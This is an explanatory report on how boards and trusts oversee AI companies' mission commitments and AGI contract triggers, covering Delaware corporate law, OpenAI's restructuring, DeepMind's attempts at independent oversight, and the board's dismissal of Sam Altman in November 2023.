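# How independent boards oversee AI developers' mission commitments and AGI contract triggers

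## What these boards are and what they are asked to decide

Several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to put a public purpose ahead of profit, or at least alongside it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, has made a similar commitment, and the founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking one. A mission commitment is a promise of this kind, whether it is legally binding or only public. Because managers and investors may have reasons to neglect these commitments, the companies set up, or tried to set up, a body to guard them, such as a charity's board, a trust or a committee.

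Some of these bodies also had to decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. A few contracts and public promises contain an AGI trigger, a condition that changes a company's rights or duties once AGI arrives or comes near. The early contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, left it to OpenAI's board to decide whether AGI had arrived.

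### Directors and their duties

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Directors rarely run the business themselves. They approve long-term plans, hire and fire the chief executive, and vote on the largest decisions, normally by simple majority at a meeting. They can also delegate most of their powers to a committee of a few directors, so a safety committee can hold real authority.

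Each director owes two fiduciary duties: loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the body the director serves and not for oneself, and care, which means deciding on adequate information. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Generally, only gross negligence counts as a failure of care. A company may also free its directors from paying damages for lapses of care, though not for disloyalty.

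In an ordinary company, the directors' duty is to the corporation and its stockholders. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms insist on board seats when they invest in start-ups, and that the stockholders to whom the board answers are largely those same firms. A charity's board meets and votes under much the same Delaware rules, but a charity has no stockholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general usually enforces that duty.

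Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief executive, said in 2015 that an attraction of the nonprofit form was that the founders had no duty to shareholders and could do whatever they thought best. In an early email to co-founder Elon Musk, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Fan and Nguyen think it highly unlikely that the founders had the expertise to do so. The plan also gave no vote to anyone outside the five who had a stake in the decision.

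### Public benefit corporations and special shares

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can make money for its stockholders, but its certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. According to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so serves the stockholders financially.

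The balancing duty gives directors latitude but gives other people few ways to enforce it. Directors owe no duty under it to the public beneficiaries, so a person whom the company harms cannot sue over a bad balance. Only stockholders can sue, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million of stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued a 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion in October 2025, which makes 2% worth about $10 billion. The company must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but the public sees the report only if the company's own rules provide for that. Since 2020, Cooley notes, a company has no longer needed a supermajority of stockholders to give up PBC status.

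Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. A private PBC that needed money had raised it from two existing investors, on terms that would lift their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85% (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests. It dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision if it was informed and disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. This protects a board that turns down money for the sake of the mission, and presumably gives equal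 protection to one that takes money at the mission's expense.

Much therefore depends on who the directors are. Stockholders normally elect them, with votes in proportion to their shares, but the Delaware Code allows a certificate of incorporation to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, regardless of what that class is worth. Suppose a company sells ten million ordinary shares to investors and issues a trust one special share with the right to elect three of the five directors. The trust can then choose a majority of the board while owning almost none of the company. Under section 141(k), only the holder of the special share can vote those three directors out without cause.

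Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of stock of this kind. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the for-profit company. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by campaigners who want OpenAI held to its charitable purpose, only the nonprofit can appoint these directors, but others can also remove them. Appointing directors is also different from instructing them, because once in office they owe their duties to the company whose board they sit on.

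### OpenAI's three forms and its definition of AGI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research nonprofit. In 2019, as the cost of computing power grew, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI later explained that the cap had made sense when a single dominant AGI effort looked likely. On October 28, 2025, it announced its present structure, in which the nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit is OpenAI Group PBC. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the restructure removed the caps and gave every holder ordinary equity. The Foundation started with 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors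 held the remaining 47%. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also joined the Group's board, and OpenAI committed to having a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, a Foundation committee that can halt model releases. According to the OpenAI Foundation, two later recruits, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Most of these directors therefore owe undivided loyalty to a charity when they act for the Foundation, but must balance three sets of interests when they act for the Group.

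The mission has stayed the same throughout, and it depends on the meaning of AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates OpenAI's Charter to 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is fairly clear to read but harder to apply.

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how long a system must work alone or how much supervision it can have, so a system that works alone for a day and then needs a person to check the result might or might not qualify. "Most" could refer to tasks, occupations, hours or wages. A system that beats people in 60% of occupations, which together pay 40% of all wages, would qualify if "most" refers to occupations but not if it refers to wages. "Economically valuable" leaves open whether to include physical work and how to treat work whose price collapses because a machine does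 it cheaply. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best specialist.

The Charter contains no test for AGI and doesn't specify who decides whether it has been reached, so whoever applies the definition has to write much of it first. Not all definitions set a single threshold. METR notes that a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind graded AGI in five levels, starting with "Emerging". A scale like that suits research better than a contract, which needs a definite point at which rights change.

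### What directors know

Directors need facts to apply any definition, and they get most of them from the managers they supervise. The gap between what managers and the board know is called an information asymmetry. Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, trace it to the way American public companies run their boards. Independent directors work part-time and typically meet every two months, and management largely shapes the agenda and selects the papers. As a result, even able directors are "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

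Gilson and Gordon's example is the bank JPMorgan Chase. Between 1976 and 2017, its workforce grew from fewer than 10,000 people to more than 250,000, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. In that period, it lost $6.2 billion on trades that purportedly reduced its risk. Directors of a listed company have one source of information that management does not prepare, the share price, which reflects research by outside analysts. They have no comparable market measure of whether the company is keeping to its mission.

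Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, add that a typical board has ten members, meets eight times a year and, at large companies, must read hundreds of pages beforehand. After interviewing directors, they conclude that the board's shared attention is its scarcest resource, and they want regulators to consider withdrawing some of the duties they have placed on boards. Fan and Nguyen instead propose a law that would require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. The overload argument seems weaker for a body like the OpenAI Foundation than for a bank or a retailer, since safety is a large part of the reason such a body has control at all. But Gilson and Gordon warn that committees create silos, and directors outside a committee may defer to those on it.

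Delaware law allows for this dependence. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. Uebler (2010) observed that this protection was by then more than sixty years old and that boards often have no choice but to rely on specialists. Delaware still expects directors to read management's information critically. But if a company's researchers wrongly report that a new model is nowhere near AGI, and the board agrees after asking some questions, the directors have probably breached no duty and their mistaken decision stands.

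Delaware courts have held, however, in a line of cases that starts with *In re Caremark* in 1996, that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to its attention, and must then monitor it. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, from June 2019, shows how a board can fall short of this duty. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had a contamination outbreak in 2015 that was linked to three deaths. In *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, Frawley, Frumkin and Veeraraghavan (2019) recount allegations that tests had found listeria in the company's plants from 2013, yet the board's minutes from before the outbreak never mentioned food safety. According to a case note on the legal site JD Supra, the board also had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on the subject and no schedule for discussing it.

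Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food rules, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not amount to oversight by the board. It called food safety "mission critical" to the business and let the suit go ahead. (The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the court was testing the allegations and made no finding that they were true.)

For an AI developer, the obvious counterpart is a dangerous capability in a model, and a board with no channel for hearing about one would be at serious legal risk. The duty is still modest. Directors have wide discretion in designing the monitoring system, and according to American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, the court summed up the required good-faith effort as "try". A board that receives regular safety reports and minutes its discussion of them will usually have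 done enough, even if the reports were mistaken. Failing to set up any monitoring can count as disloyalty, for which directors may have to pay damages, but under the PBC rules a poor balance between mission and profit does not count as disloyalty unless a director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise.

### The conditions a board may have to judge

An AGI trigger in a contract has force because the counterparty stands to lose a great deal from a wrong call and can take the matter to court. The main case is the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, describes one version in which AGI means systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. An accountant could check the second condition, but it measures money, and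 a system might meet either condition without the other.

A charter promise tied to AGI has no counterparty. For example, OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting that rival. No rival signed this promise, and it is hard to see who could sue to enforce it.

Capability thresholds, which are easy to confuse with AGI, are part of a company's own safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each threshold specifies the safeguards required when a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to build biological weapons. Staff can test for such an ability, so a threshold is far easier to apply than the Charter's definition of AGI. The company also writes the threshold, runs the tests and can revise both. A model may cross a threshold without being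 AGI by any definition, and crossing one has no effect on contract terms that depend on AGI.

For any of these conditions, the value of a board's oversight depends on four things. The first is what the company promised, in what words, and whether it can change them. The second is who decides whether the condition holds. The third is what those people see, which may be the test results themselves, a summary written by management, or a press release. The fourth is what they can do about it, which may range from halting a release or dismissing the chief executive to resigning in protest.

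## Google DeepMind's attempts at an independent board, 2014 to 2021

The earliest known AGI trigger in a corporate deal dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London laboratory in 2010 to build AGI. As part of the sale, they reportedly secured a promise that Google could not take control of the technology on its own. Most of the public evidence for that promise comes from Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*.

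### The 2014 agreement

According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind. It had plenty of cash, and he had sketched out a plan to fund its research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind access to Google's money and computing power but keep it a separate entity. In the year before the acquisition, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it.

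The information about the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who said it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control. Another unnamed source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The companies had not published its members' names. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

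Suleyman had already confirmed part of this on the record in 2017, when he told Wired UK that an internal ethics board dealt with the questions AGI would raise, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. AGI was then expected in 10 to 30 years. Critics were objecting to the board's secrecy at the time because New Scientist had revealed DeepMind's access to "legally inappropriate" patient data from Britain's National Health Service. The board's existence and subject are therefore fairly well established, but its legal powers are much less so, and public accounts mention only one meeting.

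Hodson reports no definition of AGI from the agreement and no procedure for deciding whether DeepMind had built it. "Core" technology would also have needed a definition, since a working system might combine DeepMind's algorithms with Google's data, chips and software. The founders would have known the research first-hand, so they would not have had the information gap that ordinary part-time directors have. But they were also executives of a Google subsidiary, and they had a great deal of money at stake. Hodson put Hassabis's stock from the acquisition at around £100 million, and a source suggested to him that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had delayed the founders' payouts by two years.

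### The health panel

DeepMind also tried a more open form of oversight in its health business. In 2016, Suleyman launched DeepMind Health, whose Streams program was meant to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The work needed sensitive records, so he set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British healthcare and technology.

One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked for the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board but don't manage the company, and Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought its governance was more radical than Bracken expected, because members, unlike most directors, owed no duty of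 confidentiality and could speak openly.

On November 8, 2018, Google reported that it had created a healthcare division. Five days later, it was announced that DeepMind Health would join the division, and the partner hospitals had only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google, that they would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. The hospitals could refuse the transfer because they were parties to the contracts, but the panel could only object in public.

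### The bid for a separate legal structure

The founders also spent years trying to change DeepMind's legal form, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), one idea was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out as another option.

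A partial spin-out or a nonprofit structure could have changed who chose DeepMind's directors. In a partial spin-out, Google would have given up some of its shares, and the new owners could have voted for directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Google would have lost an owner's usual right to appoint them. Under the 2014 agreement, Google was the sole shareholder, so it could replace the directors of DeepMind, the company that was supposed to hold Google to the agreement.

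In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but that most of its members would be senior Google executives.

Google had a financial reason to refuse. The Verge noted in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a return on the research. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. After a separation, Google would have had to keep paying such sums with less say over the work, or DeepMind would have had to find another backer. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had the same problem and created its for-profit company in 2019.

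These accounts are not all independent of one another. Parmy Olson wrote both the Wall Street Journal story and *Supremacy*, a 2024 book that she discussed on the podcast Keen On America, so the article and the book should count as one source. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis had refused Hodson's interview requests, so Mallaby had access that Hodson lacked, but Hassabis was a party to the negotiation.

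### Who reviews the models now

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors. The merger also made the 2014 agreement harder to apply, because anyone claiming control of DeepMind's core technology would now have to separate it from everything Google Brain contributed.

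Google's review bodies are internal. Google announced an outside council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in 2019 but shut it down a week later after objections to some of its members, according to *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023). Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two current groups. The unit's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures.

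Neither description includes a power to stop a release. That power belongs to the Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the models. The forum approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety and how to spread the benefits widely.

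Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published in May 2024 and now at version 3.1, sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to certain "critical capability levels", such as giving substantial help with a large cyberattack. If the model has reached one, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

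This is presumably the Launch Review forum, but the framework's governance section names no committee or office. It states that responsibilities are clearly allocated throughout the organisation, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate concerns. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists the governance section among this version's additions and describes the update as an improvement overall.

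The reviewers have a lot of discretion, and may consider what other companies' models can already do and with what safeguards. Suppose a Gemini model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and a rival's public model could do the same with weaker protections. The reviewers could reasonably conclude that releasing Gemini would add little danger. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

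The framework has no AGI trigger. Its nearest equivalent is a capability level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. If a model reaches that level, the framework calls for much stronger security and a review of the remaining risk. Google keeps control of such a model under the framework, whereas the 2014 agreement might have given control to the Ethics Board.

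### Changes in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Pichai and Hassabis's memos to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu said the mission to benefit humanity "does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The memos describe the chair as an adviser who works closely with Pichai on strategy, not as an independent overseer, and give him no veto.

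Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The team assesses Gemini for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, among others, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article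 on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Google can change the AI Principles that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies, as well as the reviewers. In February 2025, it removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of internal lobbying failed. London staff began a union drive in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

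### Google's case, and the weakness of the agreement

There is a serious argument for Google's arrangement. Google supplies the large amounts of money and computing power that frontier research needs. Alphabet's board can dismiss executives, cut budgets and halt projects. The ethics board had only one reported meeting and had shown no sign that it could do any of these things. Delaware law also requires Alphabet's directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. A review team close to the engineers may learn of a problem sooner than outsiders who meet a few times a year.

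But Alphabet is a conventional corporation, and its directors can put humanity's interests first only where doing so also serves the stockholders. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI until August 2026, left to start a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor. Axios reported that he told the New York Times his new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests".

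The DeepMind case does not quite show that a private ethics agreement is worthless against a parent company, as is sometimes claimed. AGI had not arrived by 2021, so nothing had triggered the board's control, and Google could refuse a new legal structure without breaking the contract that Hodson describes. No court tested that contract. DeepMind also kept considerable freedom for years. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, and he attributed Hassabis's influence partly to favourable publicity and to the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to competitors.

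That kind of influence lasts only as long as the parent company values it, and by 2026 it was not enough to stop the Pentagon deal. The contract would probably have been hard to enforce even if AGI had arrived. DeepMind would have had to sue its sole shareholder, which could replace its directors or have them agree to amend the terms. If the founders had signed as individuals, they might have sued in their own names, but they would have been suing their employer over an undefined technology. Because the text was secret, neither the public nor DeepMind's staff could have known of a breach.

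Giving an outside body special voting shares in 2014 would also have required Google's consent, but only once. The Ethics Board, by contrast, depended on Google's continued cooperation to meet, see the technology and have its decisions carried out.

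## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of their company, whereas DeepMind's founders never obtained a board that could overrule Google. But OpenAI's directors lacked reliable information about the company and could not make its employees accept their decision.

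### The board and its stated reason

OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the three outside directors held equity in OpenAI, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

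Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so the outside directors needed at least one insider to join them. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (partly public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he testified that removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The timing therefore depended on these departures as well as on anything Altman did in 2023.

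Sutskever discussed his concerns with the outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

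The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI announced it the next day, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples.

This was a complaint about the information the board received, and a serious one for a part-time board. McCauley testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A director who already doubts the chief executive's word would also have trouble claiming the legal protection for relying in good faith on officers' reports.

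### What the directors said they had not been told

According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge, Toner testified that the dismissal followed a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single act. She had described some of this pattern in a 2024 podcast. The evidence is much stronger for some allegations than for others.

The best-supported claim concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Toner said the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance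 of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

Directors who had to judge whether OpenAI's AI would benefit humanity had good reason to want advance notice of a public release, even though boards do not usually approve individual products and OpenAI may not have expected ChatGPT to reach 100 million users in two months. Toner's lack of surprise suggests that the directors had grown used to being without a reporting system a year before they dismissed Altman, although setting one up was their own duty under *Caremark*.

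Altman allegedly failed to disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund for young AI companies, which raises a possible conflict of interest. Field mentions this allegation briefly among the reported reasons for the dismissal. If the fund held shares in a start-up that wanted early access to a new OpenAI model, the fund's owner might profit from granting it, so someone else would need to make or check the decision. Directors could not have arranged that without knowing who owned the fund, whether or not Altman made money from it.

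The allegation about safety processes concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of this review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

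Murati heard the statement herself, which makes this stronger evidence than most of the memo, but it does not establish what the lawyers had said. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and in 2025 he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Altman allegedly made the statement to Murati, not to the directors, so it supports the board's published reason only indirectly. If he misled the executive in charge of research and safety about a review, the directors had grounds to doubt what they were being told about reviews.

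Musk's lawyers were paying David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour. His testimony assumed that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none, which the lawyers had not yet proved. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists GPT-4's deployment in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. The deployment reportedly went ahead without approval from the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Missing that approval would be a failure of process, but it would be a failure of candour only if managers knew of it and kept it from the directors. Because Microsoft was also involved, OpenAI's managers may not have been responsible for the lapse, but the directors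 would have needed to hear about it from them either way.

Altman told the jury in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. His intent matters less for judging the board's position than for judging his character, because directors cannot oversee a major release if they learn of it from Twitter, even if the chief executive did not mean to deceive them.

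### How well the board checked its evidence

The directors' inquiry had weaknesses, most of which emerged when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about his memo in the 2025 deposition. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, without asking Brockman about it. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

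Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He told the lawyer that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

The directors did speak to Murati directly, and Toner said those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. Murati had complained to Altman in writing in September 2022, including that constant panic about projects and goals was causing chaos and staff turnover. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive even though he had at times deceived her and others. The board had therefore based much of its case on evidence from someone who opposed the dismissal, and it then named her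 interim chief executive.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience in board matters. The directors may also have had a tactical reason to hurry. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the votes against him would have fallen from four of six to three.

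Secrecy also made it hard for the board to check its concerns, because the obvious witnesses reported to Altman and any of them might have warned him. The directors could have put him on leave while outside lawyers questioned staff, which would have kept him from interfering and given him a chance to answer. That might have provoked the same revolt, but the board would not yet have committed to a conclusion.

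### The five days

The board met by video on Friday, November 17, without Brockman. It removed Altman as CEO and as a director. It also removed Brockman as chair, and although he could stay on as president, he resigned that day. Fan and Nguyen note that, by Brockman's account, Murati was the only manager who had known in advance. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and staff. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner publicly denied this and said she had not arranged the call, according to Marketing AI Institute. Both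 sides agree that the call took place. The talks ended very quickly, which Sutskever attributed to practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch. They also stood by Altman's dismissal, saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

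Later on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter threatening to follow them, with Murati's name first. Sutskever signed it too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday, November 21, that it had an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, with an initial board of former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point.

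### Why legal control was not enough

The employees' letter did most to weaken the board's position. Fan and Nguyen put the number of signatories at nearly 670 out of 700 employees, Field at more than 750, and Good Morning America at nearly all of 800. The counts differ presumably in part because people kept signing, but by any of them, more than nine in ten employees signed. They demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors and then resign. They also told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

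Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to carry out because people would have to find new jobs and would lose their colleagues. Microsoft, which had no vote on OpenAI's board, removed both obstacles by assuring the signatories that it had a position for every OpenAI employee who wanted one. They would also have continued working for Altman.

Employees also had money at stake. A sale of staff shares was pending, and a company without its researchers would have been worth far less to a buyer. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own equity that weekend. But according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, so senior staff could have a very large financial interest in the company's survival.

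The directors refused to publish their evidence. McCauley testified to hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". To weigh against that account, staff had only the board's brief announcement, which gave no examples. Murati texted Altman that the directors had privately walked her through all their reasons, but she still pressed them for a fuller justification. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team about her own part in the decision. She believed Murati was waiting to see who would win and did not realize that her own stance would help decide the outcome.

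Publishing the screenshots would probably have exposed Murati as their source, and she had little reason to accept that to support a dismissal she opposed. It is also unclear whether publishing them would have made the dismissal last. Altman kept his job after witnesses repeated many of the allegations under oath in 2026, though OpenAI had a different board by then.

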